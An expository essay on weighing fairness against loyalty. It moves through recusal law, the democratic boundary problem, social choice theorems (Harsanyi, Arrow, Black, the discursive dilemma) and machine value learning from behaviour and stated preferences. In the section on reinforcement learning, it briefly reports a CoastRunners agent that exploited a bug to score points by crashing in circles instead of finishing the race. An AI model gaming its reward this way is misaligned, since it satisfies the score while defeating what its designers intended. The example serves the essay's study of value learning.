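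The rules for judges are stricter. A US federal judge must withdraw from a case if people might reasonably question her impartiality, which can include cases involving a friend. She must always withdraw if her spouse or a close relative is a party, or if she has a financial interest in a party, however small. She doesn't have to stop favouring her brother, because another judge will decide his case.

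How all these laws treat a person depends first on their role and then on how serious the wrong is. Relatives called as witnesses can often stay silent, workers may report but don't have to, and judges and officials must keep their families out of their decisions. Seriousness matters mainly for private loyalty, which loses its protection in English law when the victim is a child and in German law when a relative is planning murder. In public office, fairness prevails even when the stakes are trivial. For example, owning a single share can disqualify a judge. So the law has no general ranking of fairness and loyalty, though it comes close to putting fairness first for judges.

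Even these few countries disagree about a good deal, including whether a mother has to testify against her son. If Waldron is right, each country's rule can be legitimate for its own citizens even though the rules can't all be the best.

### Who gets a vote?

Waldron's argument is weaker when a law mainly affects people who can't vote on it. If the citizens of a rich country vote on how much aid to send abroad, their votes count equally, but the people who need the aid have no vote. The citizens may be fair to one another and still use the vote to favour their own group.

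Political theorists call the question of who should have a vote the boundary problem. Song (2012), in *The boundary problem in democratic theory*, takes the name from Frederick Whelan, who argued that democracy can't solve the problem because people would first have to decide who could vote on it. Joseph Schumpeter would let every society define its own people. Robert Dahl replied that Britain would then arguably count as a democracy at the end of the eighteenth century, when only one adult in twenty could vote.

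Dahl thought the best general principle was that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have a right to take part in that government. Robert Goodin, who defended special duties as a division of labour, saw a problem with this. Suppose a country of 10 million people votes on whether to dam a river that flows on to 30 million people in the next country. The people downstream are affected, and therefore entitled to vote, only if the dam is approved. So nobody can tell who should vote until the result is known, and the result depends on who votes. Goodin's solution is to include everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which means giving practically everyone in the world a vote on practically everything.

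In *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, Goodin explains why it once made sense for voters to be neighbours. People who lived near each other dealt with each other more often, more deeply, on more subjects and with more certainty. Nearness mattered only as a rough guide to those dealings. Today, a country's wars and farm subsidies can affect people on other continents, and many states claim the right to prosecute foreigners for terrorism planned abroad. Goodin suspects that citizens resist sharing the vote because it would dilute their own power. He compares them to middle-class Britons who won the vote in 1832 and were in no hurry to extend it to workers.

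Being affected by a decision doesn't always give someone a right to help make it. *Who Should Decide?* repeats Robert Nozick's example of a rejected suitor, who may care desperately whom a woman marries but has no right to vote on it. Job candidates don't sit on the hiring committee either. Goodin's defenders can answer that the principle applies only to decisions that aren't already someone's private right. But citizens of a rich country might say that its budget belongs to them just as a person's savings belong to her, and that claim is part of what the two sides disagree about. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle*, also ask whether any interest counts under the principle or only especially important ones, and whether it is enough that a decision might affect them.

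Some theorists would give a vote only to people whom a state coerces. This rule could include a migrant turned back at the border, but it would exclude a starving family that the state ignores, so it wouldn't help the people who would gain most from aid.

Song defends the state as the right unit for democratic decisions because democracy needs political equality and solidarity. Citizens have to listen to each other, give way sometimes, and pay for programmes that help people poorer than themselves, and she doubts that a constantly changing or worldwide electorate would do this. She also rejects the compromise of giving people votes in proportion to their stakes, which could give Latin Americans more say than US citizens over some American trade policies. Her argument is a good reason not to abolish national elections. But it relies on group loyalty, whose limits are in dispute, and it doesn't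 show that citizens may decide whatever they like about outsiders.

Saunders (2012), in *Defining the demos*, would limit what a group can decide instead of changing who decides. The upstream country could hold its own vote on the dam but would have no right to flood its neighbours, just as you can decorate your house without consulting the people next door but can't burn it down. This works well for harm but less well for famine relief, where the dispute is about whether outsiders have a right to the help they want. Song also discusses David Miller's suggestion that representatives of the affected foreigners could address the legislature before it votes. Citizens would then at least have to hear the objection, though they could still ignore it.

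Goodin (2010), in *Global democracy*, responds to the common criticism that giving everyone in the world a vote is unrealistic by arguing that mass voting also came very late in the development of democracy within countries. But a worldwide vote wouldn't guarantee an impartial result. If everyone in the earlier example voted for their own side, the poor would win by five to one and could leave the rich with nothing. People who are now outsiders could protect themselves, but the rich would be in the same position as the families in the valley.

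## What can voting and preference aggregation settle?

Even if everyone affected by a decision had a say, we would still need a way to combine their views into one result. Economists and political theorists study these methods in a field called social choice theory, and several of its main results are mathematical proofs. Some methods, including most elections, use only the order in which people rank the options. Others also use how strongly people feel, which could help a minority like the valley families if they needed a playground much more than the hill families did.

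### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for adding up the strengths of people's preferences. To add them up we need numbers, which he took from choices between gambles. Suppose you like a quiet evening in as much as a coin toss between going to a party and working late. If the party counts as 1 and working late as 0, the quiet evening counts as 0.5. Economists call this number the evening's utility to you.

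Harsanyi, in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, states three conditions. Each person's preferences between gambles must be consistent enough to express in such numbers. The moral preferences of whoever is judging what is best for society must be equally consistent. Finally, if at least one person prefers one option to another and nobody has the opposite preference, the judge must prefer it too. Economists call this last condition the Pareto principle. Harsanyi proved that anyone who meets all three conditions must rank options by a weighted sum of everyone's utilities:

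*W* = *a*₁*U*₁ + *a*₂*U*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*U*ₙ

Here *U*₁ is the first person's utility, *a*₁ is the weight it gets, and every weight is positive.

It may seem surprising that such mild conditions lead to a sum. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain why with an example about sharing out fruit, and their argument works just as well for two children who both want to go to summer camp. We could toss a coin to decide whether both go or neither does. Or we could toss it to decide which one of them goes. Each child has a 50% chance either way, so neither child has any reason to prefer one toss to the other. On the version of the Pareto principle that Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use, the two tosses are therefore equally good. If the value of nobody going is 0, it follows that

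½ *W*(both go) = ½ *W*(only the first goes) + ½ *W*(only the second goes)

The value of sending both is therefore the sum of the values of sending each alone.

Someone who cares about fairness may object that the two tosses differ in a way that matters, even though the children's chances are the same. With the first toss the children share the same fate, while with the second, one stays at home and the other leaves. Similarly, if there is one place and both children want it equally, a sum with equal weights makes tossing a coin no better than giving the place to the first child. Broome's example of the dangerous mission suggests that the second child would have a complaint.

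Amartya Sen objected that the numbers in Harsanyi's sum may not measure how well off people are. Suppose your utility is the square root of your wellbeing, which makes you cautious about risking it. Two people with 5 units of wellbeing each then have a total utility of about 4.5, while one with 10 and one with none have a total of about 3.2. Total wellbeing is 10 in both cases, so a utilitarian would be indifferent, but the sum of utilities favours the equal split. Harsanyi thought that the risks people will take for something do show how much it matters to them, and gave the example of a person who risks his life to escape a government that has barred him from university. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) add assumptions that give the sum a utilitarian meaning, and conclude that Harsanyi's argument was incomplete, not flawed.

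That dispute is about how to treat the badly off, and both sides can agree that it doesn't matter who the badly off are. Loyal people have more reason to question the weights. The three conditions allow any positive weights, so a judge who lives on the hill could satisfy them while counting each hill family twice and each valley family once. To get equal weights, Harsanyi adds a fourth condition, that the judge treats all individuals alike. A father who thinks he should save his own child instead of a stranger's will reject this condition, at least as a guide to what he should do.

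Harsanyi also builds impartiality into his definition of moral preferences, which give everyone's interests the same weight. He says everyone has these as well as personal preferences, which usually favour family and friends. On this definition, the father's wish to save his own child can't be a moral preference, however strongly he feels he ought to do it. But a partialist can accept the definition and still ask why he should act on moral preferences in that sense. Given its first three conditions, the theorem is a strong argument for adding, but it gives no reason to count everyone equally.

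### Counting people who care about each other

Even if we accept equal weights, we still have to decide what to add up, because people's preferences may already include their loyalties. *Harsanyi's aggregation theorem without selfish preferences* (1986) shows that the theorem doesn't require people to be selfish, but loyal preferences affect which option has the highest total.

Imagine an office with three employees, A, B and C. A and B are friends, and each gives the other's welfare half as much weight as their own. C is new, and nobody in the office gives any weight to C's welfare. C cares only about C. If *w* stands for how well someone's own life goes, their utilities are

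*U*(A) = *w*(A) + 0.5*w*(B)

*U*(B) = *w*(B) + 0.5*w*(A)

*U*(C) = *w*(C)

The firm has one place on a training course, which would benefit A by 0.7 or C by 1.

| | A gets the place | C gets the place |
|---|---|---|
| A's utility | 0.7 | 0 |
| B's utility | 0.35 | 0 |
| C's utility | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 1.05 | 1 |

A gets the place, although C would benefit more from it. Adding the three utilities counts A's and B's welfare 1.5 times each and C's once, so A gets the place whenever the benefit to A is more than two-thirds of the benefit to C. The advantage grows with the number of friends. In a group of eleven who all care about each other this much, each member's welfare counts six times.

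We could correct this by giving A's and B's preferences a weight of two-thirds each. Each person's welfare then has a weight of 1, and C gets the place. But A and B could complain that their wishes count for less than C's because they care about someone else. When some people are better loved than others, counting everyone's preferences equally can give a different answer from counting everyone's welfare equally. Harsanyi's condition that we treat individuals alike doesn't determine which to choose.

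### Laundering preferences

Ronald Dworkin proposed leaving B's concern for A out of the sum. In *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, Chang (2000) explains that Dworkin distinguishes personal preferences, which are for your own enjoyment of goods or opportunities, from external preferences, which are about how these go to others. A white applicant might favour a segregated law school because it improves his own chances of getting in, a personal preference, or because he despises black people, an external one. External preferences can also be kind. Chang describes a white man who is glad when black people succeed but gladder when other white people do.

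Dworkin objected that if we count external preferences, your chance of getting what you want depends partly on how much other people respect or like you, which is exactly C's complaint. He called counting these preferences double counting, but H. L. A. Hart replied that leaving out part of what someone wants is undercounting. B has only one set of preferences and is asking us to count it once. Chang sides with Hart on this point, since counting external preferences looks like double counting only to someone who has already decided they shouldn't count.

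Dworkin has a better argument about hostile preferences. A utilitarian thinks that everyone's preferences deserve equal weight, while a Nazi wants Jews to have less of what they want because they are Jews. Dworkin says that the utilitarian can't treat this as one more taste to satisfy, because it denies the principle that led the utilitarian to count preferences. But B's preference doesn't deny that principle, because B likes A without believing that C is worth less. Chang would still exclude such sympathies from public decisions, because they let favouritism toward relatives or one's own tribe affect the result. It is reasonable to want this, but wanting it already puts impartiality ahead of loyalty.

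Robert Goodin calls this kind of filtering "laundering preferences". Real votes are hard to filter because a ballot doesn't show whether someone voted for their own good or a friend's. Dworkin therefore defended individual rights as a practical substitute. If every employee had a right to a turn on the training course, A and B couldn't deprive C of a turn by caring about each other.

Harsanyi changed his mind about which preferences to exclude. At first he excluded only antisocial ones, such as sadism, envy and malice, and kept those that favour family and friends. He argued that the part of a person that wants to hurt others has no claim on anyone's goodwill, although the rest of the person does. By 1988 he had accepted Dworkin's view that utilitarians should exclude all external preferences, including altruistic ones.

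Each person's welfare then goes into the sum once, so everyone counts equally again. But this leaves out loyalty, which may be what people care about most. Harsanyi himself insists, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, that parents who make sacrifices for their children do so mainly for the children's happiness and not for their own. Suppose a mother gives her son's welfare twice the weight of her own, and wants to give up 1.5 units of her welfare so that he can gain 1. By her weighting this is a net gain of 0.5, since his gain counts as 2. Her son wants it too, and nobody else is affected. But the laundered sum falls by 0.5. Laundering can therefore count against a change that everyone affected wants, which violates the Pareto principle, at least if we apply the principle to people's actual preferences.

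Counting all external preferences is worse for unpopular people. Bernard Williams imagined a prejudiced majority that finds the mere presence of a small minority very disagreeable. If we count that displeasure, a large enough majority could justify removing the minority. Hare thought such cases were too unlikely to test a moral theory, because nobody's prejudice is strong enough to outweigh the suffering it would cause. Chang replies that we can always add more prejudiced people or reduce the number of victims. C's case doesn't require prejudice, since A and B can win without wishing C any harm.

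### Two ways to count some loyalty

Ng's *Utility, informed preference, or happiness* (1999) looks for a middle way by separating two ways of caring about others. If your friend's success makes you happier, Ng calls this "minding" and would count your happiness like anyone else's. If you want your friend to succeed even at some cost to your own happiness, he calls this "concerning" and would leave that preference out of the sum, which already includes your friend's welfare.

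Ng shows that pure concern exists with a thought experiment in which a devil makes you press one of two buttons. The first sends you to a paradise and everyone else to hell. The second sends you to a very slightly worse paradise and everyone else somewhere pleasant. You will forget the choice at once, so guilt can't reduce your happiness. Most people would press the second button, even though it would make them slightly less happy.

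Under Ng's rule, the result in the office case depends on how much pleasure B would feel if A got the place. A's benefit of 0.7 outweighs C's benefit of 1 only if B feels more than 0.3 units of pleasure. B's concern for A was worth 0.35, so B would have to feel nearly all of it as pleasure. If B would mostly just think it good that A had the place, C gets it.

This removes the double counting but not the advantage of being loved. Ng accepts this. He imagines a lottery to decide which of two people dies, one with no close friends and the other with many relatives who love her. He says most people would hope the second survives, because her death would cause more grief. They probably would, but it is less clear that a hospital should choose its patients that way. The rule also counts the displeasure of Williams's prejudiced majority, since they really feel it. Ng says we may have to ignore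 many such feelings because of practical difficulties and bad side effects, but this would make the minority's protection depend on those difficulties.

Chang would count preferences that come from your moral views or affections when they concern how you live, but not when they concern what others get. He points out that if such preferences never counted, a planner would have a reason to stop environmentalists from recycling, because the satisfaction they get from it comes from their moral beliefs. On his view, the mother may make her sacrifice and B may spend every evening helping A study, but the firm should ignore B's wishes when it awards the training place.

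This seems the better of the two, because it lets people act on their loyalties without giving their friends extra weight in public decisions. It also fits the partialist view that you may favour a friend with what is yours to give. It is less useful when a single act belongs to both spheres. For example, keeping quiet about a friend's theft is part of your friendship, but it also affects who ends up with the firm's $1,000.

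### A vote that goes in circles

All these methods require comparing how much different people gain. Harsanyi thought we do this by imagining ourselves in someone else's place, with their tastes and background, and assuming that anyone in that position would react in much the same way. He admitted that nobody can test this assumption directly, but said we make such comparisons every day, as when a family on a trip has to decide who gets the last nut. He also warned that our estimates may be quite wrong for people we know little about, which puts strangers at a disadvantage even when we try to be fair.

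Voting avoids such comparisons, because voters can just rank the options. Suppose three employees have to agree on what staff should do when a friend steals from the firm. They rank the options as follows.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | Report | Press to confess | Stay silent |
| Voter 2 | Press to confess | Stay silent | Report |
| Voter 3 | Stay silent | Report | Press to confess |

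Voter 1 puts fairness first, and Voter 2 wants to protect the friend, but only within limits. Voter 3 dislikes half-measures. She thinks a friend should keep the secret, and that anyone who won't should go to the manager openly rather than threaten the friend with exposure.

Voters 1 and 3 prefer reporting to pressing the friend, Voters 1 and 2 prefer pressing the friend to staying silent, and Voters 2 and 3 prefer staying silent to reporting. Each option therefore loses to another by two votes to one, even though each voter's ranking is consistent. Whatever the group chooses, two of its three members would prefer the same alternative.

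The chair could end the argument by holding a vote between two options and then pitting the winner against the third. If the first vote is between reporting and pressing, reporting wins and then loses to silence. If the first vote is between pressing and silence, pressing wins and then loses to reporting. The option left until last always wins, so the chair can get any result she likes by choosing the order.

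Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that changing the voting system can't remove every problem of this kind. Suppose a method turns any set of individual rankings of at least three options into a consistent group ranking. Suppose also that it ranks one option above another whenever everyone does, and that its ranking of any two options depends only on how people rank those two. Arrow showed that any such method makes one person a dictator, whose strict preferences always become the group's.

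Giving points for each place avoids the cycle but breaks the last condition. With 2 points for first place and 1 for second, all three options in the example tie on 3 points. If Voter 3 moves pressing the friend from last place to second, reporting drops to 2 points and falls behind silence, which stays on 3, although no voter has changed how they rank those two. The rescaled scores for moral uncertainty had a similar fault, since the possibility of framing the clerk changed the order of the other options.

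### Disagreement along one line

Arrow's conditions require a method to work for every possible set of rankings. Mongin and Pivato (2018) note that he stated his theorem for an unstructured set of options. But the options in disputes about loyalty often have a structure. We can place them on a line from fairness to loyalty, with reporting at one end, pressing the friend in the middle and silence at the other end. The economist Duncan Black showed in the 1940s that majority voting works well if everyone's views fit such a line.

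To fit the line, each voter must have a favourite position and like other positions less the further they are from it on either side. Political scientists call such preferences single-peaked. With the three options here, this only requires that nobody ranks pressing the friend last. Only voter 3 does. If she instead ranked silence first, pressing second and reporting last, pressing the friend would beat both alternatives by two votes to one.

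With more positions, the winner is the median, which has as many voters' favourites on one side as on the other. Suppose nine employees are choosing how many days to give a friend to repay the money before anyone reports the theft. Their favourite numbers are 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 7, 14 and 30, so the median is 3. In a vote between 3 days and 7, the five people whose favourites are 3 or less form a majority for 3. For the same reason, 3 beats every other number. Nobody can gain by exaggerating, because the median would still be 3 if the most loyal employee asked for 300 days instead of 30.

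Black's result helps people who disagree about how much loyalty to allow, since they can settle on a rule without agreeing on a reason for it. But it doesn't show that the rule is right. If the nine employees were all friends of the thief, their median might be 60 days, and the firm's owner would have no vote.

The condition is most likely to hold when people see the options as different amounts of the same thing. It can fail when someone rejects compromise on principle, as Voter 3 does. Euthyphro might also think that helping a killer escape prosecution by apologising is worse than leaving the matter alone. The condition can also fail when the options differ in a second way, such as whether the whole office finds out. Someone might accept a private warning or a proper investigation but hate a public confession, wherever it falls on the line.

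Majority voting also fails when groups disagree about whom to favour. Suppose three families vote on how to divide $90, and each wants as much as possible. A division of 45, 45 and 0 loses to 0, 60 and 30, because the second and third families both gain. That division loses to 30, 0 and 60, which is better for the first and third families, and this in turn loses to the original 45, 45 and 0, which is better for the first and second. The three families' interests can't be placed on a single scale, and under any division some pair of families could do better by joining together. Voting is therefore better at settling how much group loyalty to allow than at deciding which group to favour.

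### Three judges with reasons

A court has to give reasons for its result, and majority voting can make the reasons contradict the result. Suppose three judges must decide whether an employee should report a friend. They all agree that he should if, and only if, the wrong is serious and no tie of loyalty outweighs it. They vote on each condition.

| | The wrong is serious | No tie of loyalty outweighs it | Report |
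|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent. Judge 2 thinks the theft is serious but the friendship outweighs it, while Judge 3 thinks friendship wouldn't excuse silence but the theft is too small to matter. Yet the court as a whole holds that the wrong is serious, that no loyalty outweighs it, and that the employee need not report it. The philosopher Philip Pettit named this problem the discursive dilemma, building on work by the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager on how courts decide cases.

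The court can avoid the contradiction by voting only on the reasons and letting the result follow, in which case the employee must report, or by voting only on the result, in which case he need not. Voting on the reasons gives the next employee a rule to follow and commits the court to treating similar friendships alike, but it requires this employee to report even though two of the three judges think he doesn't have to. Voting on the result follows the majority's conclusion in this case but leaves the court without a reason that a majority accepts.

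The first method is vulnerable to strategic voting. If Judge 2 cares most about sparing the friend, he can pretend to think the theft is trivial. The majority would then hold that the wrong isn't serious, and the employee could keep quiet. Voting on the result removes that temptation but gives the public less reasoning to challenge. Christian List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no procedure can avoid such contradictions for every set of consistent opinions if it gives all the judges equal influence and treats every question the same way.

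When the employee faces prison for staying silent, there is a good case for voting on the result, since most of the judges think he did nothing wrong. When the court is setting a rule for every workplace, voting on the reasons seems better, because people can't follow a verdict without knowing what it depends on. In both cases someone has to choose the method before the judges vote, and if that person can guess the judges' opinions, they can choose the method that gives the result they want.

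### What people must decide before they count

These theorems narrow the possible answers but don't rank fairness above loyalty. Harsanyi's theorem shows that meeting his three conditions requires adding up utilities, but it allows many sets of weights. Arrow's theorem rules out a perfect voting system based on rankings alone, but a fair vote is still possible on a question where people's views lie on one line.

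Someone also has to decide which options go on the ballot. If the three employees had never thought of pressing the friend to confess, they would have voted only on reporting and silence. Silence would have won two to one, and there would have been no cycle to make anyone doubt the result.

The hardest choice is whether to count loyalty as one more preference to satisfy or leave it out of the total. If A, B and C vote on this according to their own interests, counting loyalty will win two to one, because A and B gain when the firm counts their concern for each other and C loses. C could reasonably object that the vote has already given A and B the advantage it was supposed to decide on. To answer C, they need an argument about what people owe to someone who has no friends in the office, which a larger majority wouldn't provide.

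## How can a machine learn values that conflict?

A machine that makes decisions for someone will face cases that nobody has asked her about. Researchers in value learning therefore try to have machines infer what people value from their choices, judgements or statements. They find the conflict between fairness and loyalty even within one person's values, before they combine the views of many people.

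### Working backwards from behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, a rule for scoring what happens, and a machine finds the behaviour that scores highest. The programmer can easily score the wrong thing. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, a machine found a bug that let it earn a high score by crashing round in circles, so it never finished the course.

In inverse reinforcement learning, which dates from about 2000, the machine observes what people do and infers the reward function that best explains it. It can then use that function in situations where it has no human behaviour to copy.

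Many versions assume that people make random slips but otherwise choose what they value more. Suppose Dana often has to choose between reporting a friend's petty thefts and staying silent, and *V* stands for how much she values each option. The usual formula for the chance that she stays silent is

*P*(silent) = e^*V*(silent) / (e^*V*(silent) + e^*V*(report))

If Dana stays silent 80% of the time, silence is four times as likely as reporting, so the machine infers that silence is worth about 1.4 more to her (the natural logarithm of 4) and concludes that she puts loyalty first. But she would behave the same way if she thought reporting was better by 1 and her dread of confrontation pulled her 2.4 toward silence, because the difference would still be 1.4. Watching her more times wouldn't show the machine which explanation is right.

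Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this problem is general. They describe a person as a reward function *R*, which is what she wants, and a planner *p*, which turns what she wants into what she does and includes all her biases and lapses. Her behaviour *π* is then

*p*(*R*) = *π*

A machine that observes only the behaviour *π* can explain it with any reward function, because some planner would turn that function into the same behaviour.

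Choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists often do, doesn't resolve this ambiguity. The simplest explanations of Dana's silence include that she wants nothing and acts from habit, that she wants whatever she does, and that she wants the reverse and always chooses badly. A realistic account, with two values and some particular weaknesses, takes longer to write down. Even if the machine found that account, its opposite would be about as simple, because reversing both her values and her planning takes only two minus signs. Armstrong and Mindermann prove most of this, given a reasonable programming language, but only conjecture that the realistic account is more complex. The conjecture is plausible given how many biases psychologists have found.

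### Loyal or weak-willed?

People infer each other's motives and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what others probably want and what counts as a mistake. Nobody can infer these assumptions from behaviour alone, so programmers have to supply them.

In one of their examples, Alice has a strong hand at poker and matches a bet by Bob, who is playing as if his hand were stronger. She may want his money and think she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and think his confidence means he has the better hand. We could find out by watching what she does when she knows his cards. We could also watch what Dana does when she can report a theft without her friend ever learning who reported it. If she reports it, dread probably explains her earlier silence. If she still says nothing, loyalty is more likely.

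We could also ask Dana what she thinks is right, and assume that her considered judgement shows her values better than what she does under pressure. On that assumption, evidence about people in general suggests that a machine should treat generosity to friends as something they value, because asking what was right barely changed how people divided money. But people seem to doubt that they should shield a friend who has committed a crime, so silence about a theft is more likely to be a lapse.

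A person's feelings and precautions are also evidence of what they value. *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*, a post by Armstrong, describes a man who loves bacon but wants to be slim. His shame when he eats it and his efforts to put it out of reach show that he values being slim even while he is eating. If Dana asked for a transfer to avoid ever having to check her friend's accounts, we could read that the same way. *New year, new research agenda post* describes a smoker who wants cigarettes but also wants anyone who models her to treat this as an addiction, not a true preference. Dana might likewise say that her silence isn't a true preference, or she might be proud of it.

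A machine can still learn the wrong values if it relies on what people say about their own lapses. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn believes he has a duty to turn in Jim, the runaway slave he is travelling with, and thinks himself wicked for not doing it. A machine that relied on Huck's moral judgement over his conduct would treat his loyalty to Jim as a weakness, though most readers think it is the best thing about him. More evidence narrows the possible interpretations of a person's values, but someone has to decide which evidence counts.

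### Learning from the people you respect

Children have the machine's problem too, since they have to work out how adults weigh different people's interests from a limited number of examples. Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, built a computer model of how they might do it. Each person in the model has a utility of

*U* = (1 − *c*)*w*(self) + *c*[*a*₁*w*(1) + *a*₂*w*(2) + …]

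Here *w* is how well a person's life goes, *c* is how much she cares about others, and *a*₁ is the weight she gives to the first of them.

Nobody could learn a separate weight for everyone on earth, so the model puts weights on six relations: being oneself, being family, belonging to the same group, exchanging favours, belonging to the same cooperative community, and being a person. Someone who has several of these relations to you gets the sum of those weights, plus an adjustment for any feelings the relations don't explain.

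Suppose Dana's weights are 0.2 for herself, 0.2 for family, 0.1 for compatriots, 0.2 for friends she exchanges favours with, 0.1 for people at her firm and 0.2 for everyone. A friend at work who is also a compatriot then gets a total weight of 0.6, a junior clerk from the same country gets 0.4, and a foreign customer gets 0.2. If reporting the friend would lower his welfare by 10 units, Dana will tend to stay silent unless her silence would lower the clerk's welfare by more than 15 units or the customer's by more than 30.

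A learner runs this calculation in reverse. If Dana stays silent when the clerk stands to lose 12 and reports when the clerk stands to lose 20, she probably gives her friend's losses between 1.2 and 2 times as much weight as the clerk's. The learner also assumes that members of a group have similar weights, so after observing a few of Dana's compatriots, it can estimate how another will treat his brother before observing any of his choices.

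Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested this on a simulated society of 20 people in two groups, in which everyone had one relative. The learner saw 500, 1,000 or 2,000 choices, all different and mostly made by its own relative and group. It soon inferred its own side's weights quite accurately but remained very unsure about the other group's. It also quickly worked out who belonged to the cooperative community, but it took longer to identify friendships and made more mistakes about them, because there were few. The simulated people followed the same formula that the learner was using, so the test shows that the method can recover people's weights if they choose in this way, but not that they do.

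The model avoids the identification problem by assuming that people's only lapses are random slips, so it would treat Dana's dread of confrontation as a high weight on friends. It also accounts for promises, and for the difference between helping a friend and concealing a wrong, only through their effects on people's welfare. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) uses a similar model to learn from people's moral judgements about what self-driving cars should do, a setting where promises and friendships rarely matter.

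A learner that knows what other people value must still decide what to value. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues suggest that learners want to share the values of the people they care about and also want their values to fit their own feelings. For example, a girl who respects her father twice as much as her teacher might take a weighted average of their views. If her father gives a group a weight of 0.4 and her teacher gives it 0.1, she would give it 0.3. If she then comes to love one outsider, he matters more to her than her principles imply, and she can remove the mismatch by giving more weight to his whole group.

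Averaging alone can only spread values that some people already hold, so Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues need the second mechanism to explain how a society comes to value people whom hardly anyone valued before. They think it could help explain why attitudes to same-sex marriage changed within a generation. Averaging can also favor loyalty over fairness, because a learner who starts out caring mostly about her own group will learn mostly from its members. The values of a machine built this way would therefore depend heavily on whom its designers told it to respect first.

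### Preferences about preferences

Stuart Armstrong, who helped prove that behaviour alone isn't enough to infer a person's values, later proposed also using the mental models with which people judge options. He describes the proposal in a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019). These models leave out nearly all of the world. For example, someone who would like a friend to come to the cinema compares the evening with and without the friend, and doesn't think about anything else. Armstrong calls such a judgement a partial preference. A machine would collect a person's partial preferences, estimate how strong each one is, and combine them into a single utility function.

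When partial preferences conflict, the machine mostly adds them up, since few are exact opposites and some option usually satisfies both to a degree. It also consults the person's meta-preferences, which can raise or lower the weight of other preferences. *Full toy model for preference learning* applies this to a robot that sorts blue eggs and red cubes into bins. The robot has some odd preferences about objects on the conveyor belt, and a meta-preference that only the bins should matter. The meta-preference is stronger than the odd preferences, so it reduces their weights to zero.

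Suppose Dana has three preferences about the embezzling friend. She wants to protect her friend, with a weight of 6, and she wants equal treatment for like cases, with a weight of 4. She also wants not to favour friends when she is acting for the firm. This third preference has a weight of 5, which is subtracted from the weight of the first whenever she is on duty. Reporting satisfies only her preference for equal treatment, and silence satisfies only her preference for protecting her friend. Pressing the friend to confess gives her, say, 70% of the protection she wants and 60% of the equal treatment.

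*Resolving human values, completely and adequately* describes an earlier version of the method, in which the machine goes through a person's preferences in some order and each one can affect only those that come after it. If Dana's wish about duty comes before her preference for protecting her friend, it cuts that preference's weight from 6 to 1, but if it comes after, the weight stays at 6. Armstrong didn't want the result to depend on an arbitrary order, so he averaged over every possible order, which gives a weight of 3.5 here.

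| | Weight on protecting the friend | Report | Press to confess | Stay silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off duty | 6 | 4 | 6.6 | 6 |
| On duty, wish about duty first | 1 | 4 | 3.1 | 1 |
| On duty, protection first | 6 | 4 | 6.6 | 6 |
| On duty, average of all orders | 3.5 | 4 | 4.9 | 3.5 |

When Dana is on duty, she should report the theft at once if her wish about duty comes first, and press her friend to confess if it comes later or if we take the average. If the friend refuses, the average favours reporting by 4 to 3.5. But suppose Dana also resents letting a job decide how she treats her friends, and this lowers her wish about duty by 4. The average weight on protecting her friend then rises to about 4.2, which narrowly favours staying silent.

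Armstrong's later version works from the top down, always applying meta-preferences before the preferences they are about. This seems more faithful to Dana, because her wish about duty is pointless if it can be applied too late to change anything. Averaging, however, gives an answer when two meta-preferences oppose each other and neither is on top. The regress of rules about rules is a risk here too, and Armstrong stops it with default steps that a person's meta-preferences can modify but can't prevent from reaching a result.

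He aims for an adequate answer, not an ideal one. The final utility function should avoid disasters and stay close to the person's original preferences, except those that rest on false beliefs. He admits that the hardest cases are those in which people have no preference yet. His example is a nationalist who thinks she should obey her nation's laws, until the nation changes so much that she no longer knows what counts as her nation. Her new preferences may then depend on the order in which she hears things. If writing a few short essays can change people's answers about reporting their relatives, Dana's views on loyalty could be just as easy to influence.

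*Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* objects that the plan has too many hand-designed parts. Image recognition researchers spent years designing features by hand, then did far better with large models and a lot of computing power. The post also argues that people are unreliable about meta-preferences and often say things that would be disastrous if a machine acted on them. Dana's wish never to favour friends on duty sounds sensible, but taken literally it would stop her from choosing to sit with one at lunch. A commenter replies that the machine could look for cases where different readings of her wish give different answers, and ask her about those. The post's author doubts that this would be enough, because people contradict themselves about unfamiliar cases, though asking would probably work quite well for familiar ones like lunch and embezzlement.

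Another commenter, on Armstrong's *"Moral" as a preference label*, is only partly right to argue that a machine can't learn principles such as Kant's by observing one person, because they are about how different people's wishes should fit together. A machine could learn that Dana wants similar cases treated alike, and how strongly, but not whether she is right to want this. Armstrong's method isn't designed to determine that. If Dana cared only about her friends and approved of this, the method would give her a utility function that gave weight only to her friends.

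### What people would want after reflection

In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, proposed a more ambitious target called coherent extrapolated volition. *New year, new research agenda post* quotes him describing it as what we would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". He added that we should imagine having grown up further together, and that the machine should act on these wishes only where they converge. If the machine could predict these wishes, it wouldn't need to choose between Dana's current loyalty and her current sense of fairness, because it could consider what she would think of both after much more reflection.

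There are some good reasons to expect reflection to widen people's loyalties. Many people favour their own group partly because they hold false beliefs about outsiders, which more knowledge would correct. Knowing more would also weaken one of Sidgwick's reasons for partiality, that we understand our friends' needs but not strangers' needs. If loving one outsider can change how a person values that outsider's whole group, someone who vividly understood a great many strangers' lives might change a good deal. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues cite Peter Singer and Steven Pinker, who think people's circle of concern has tended to expand over history.

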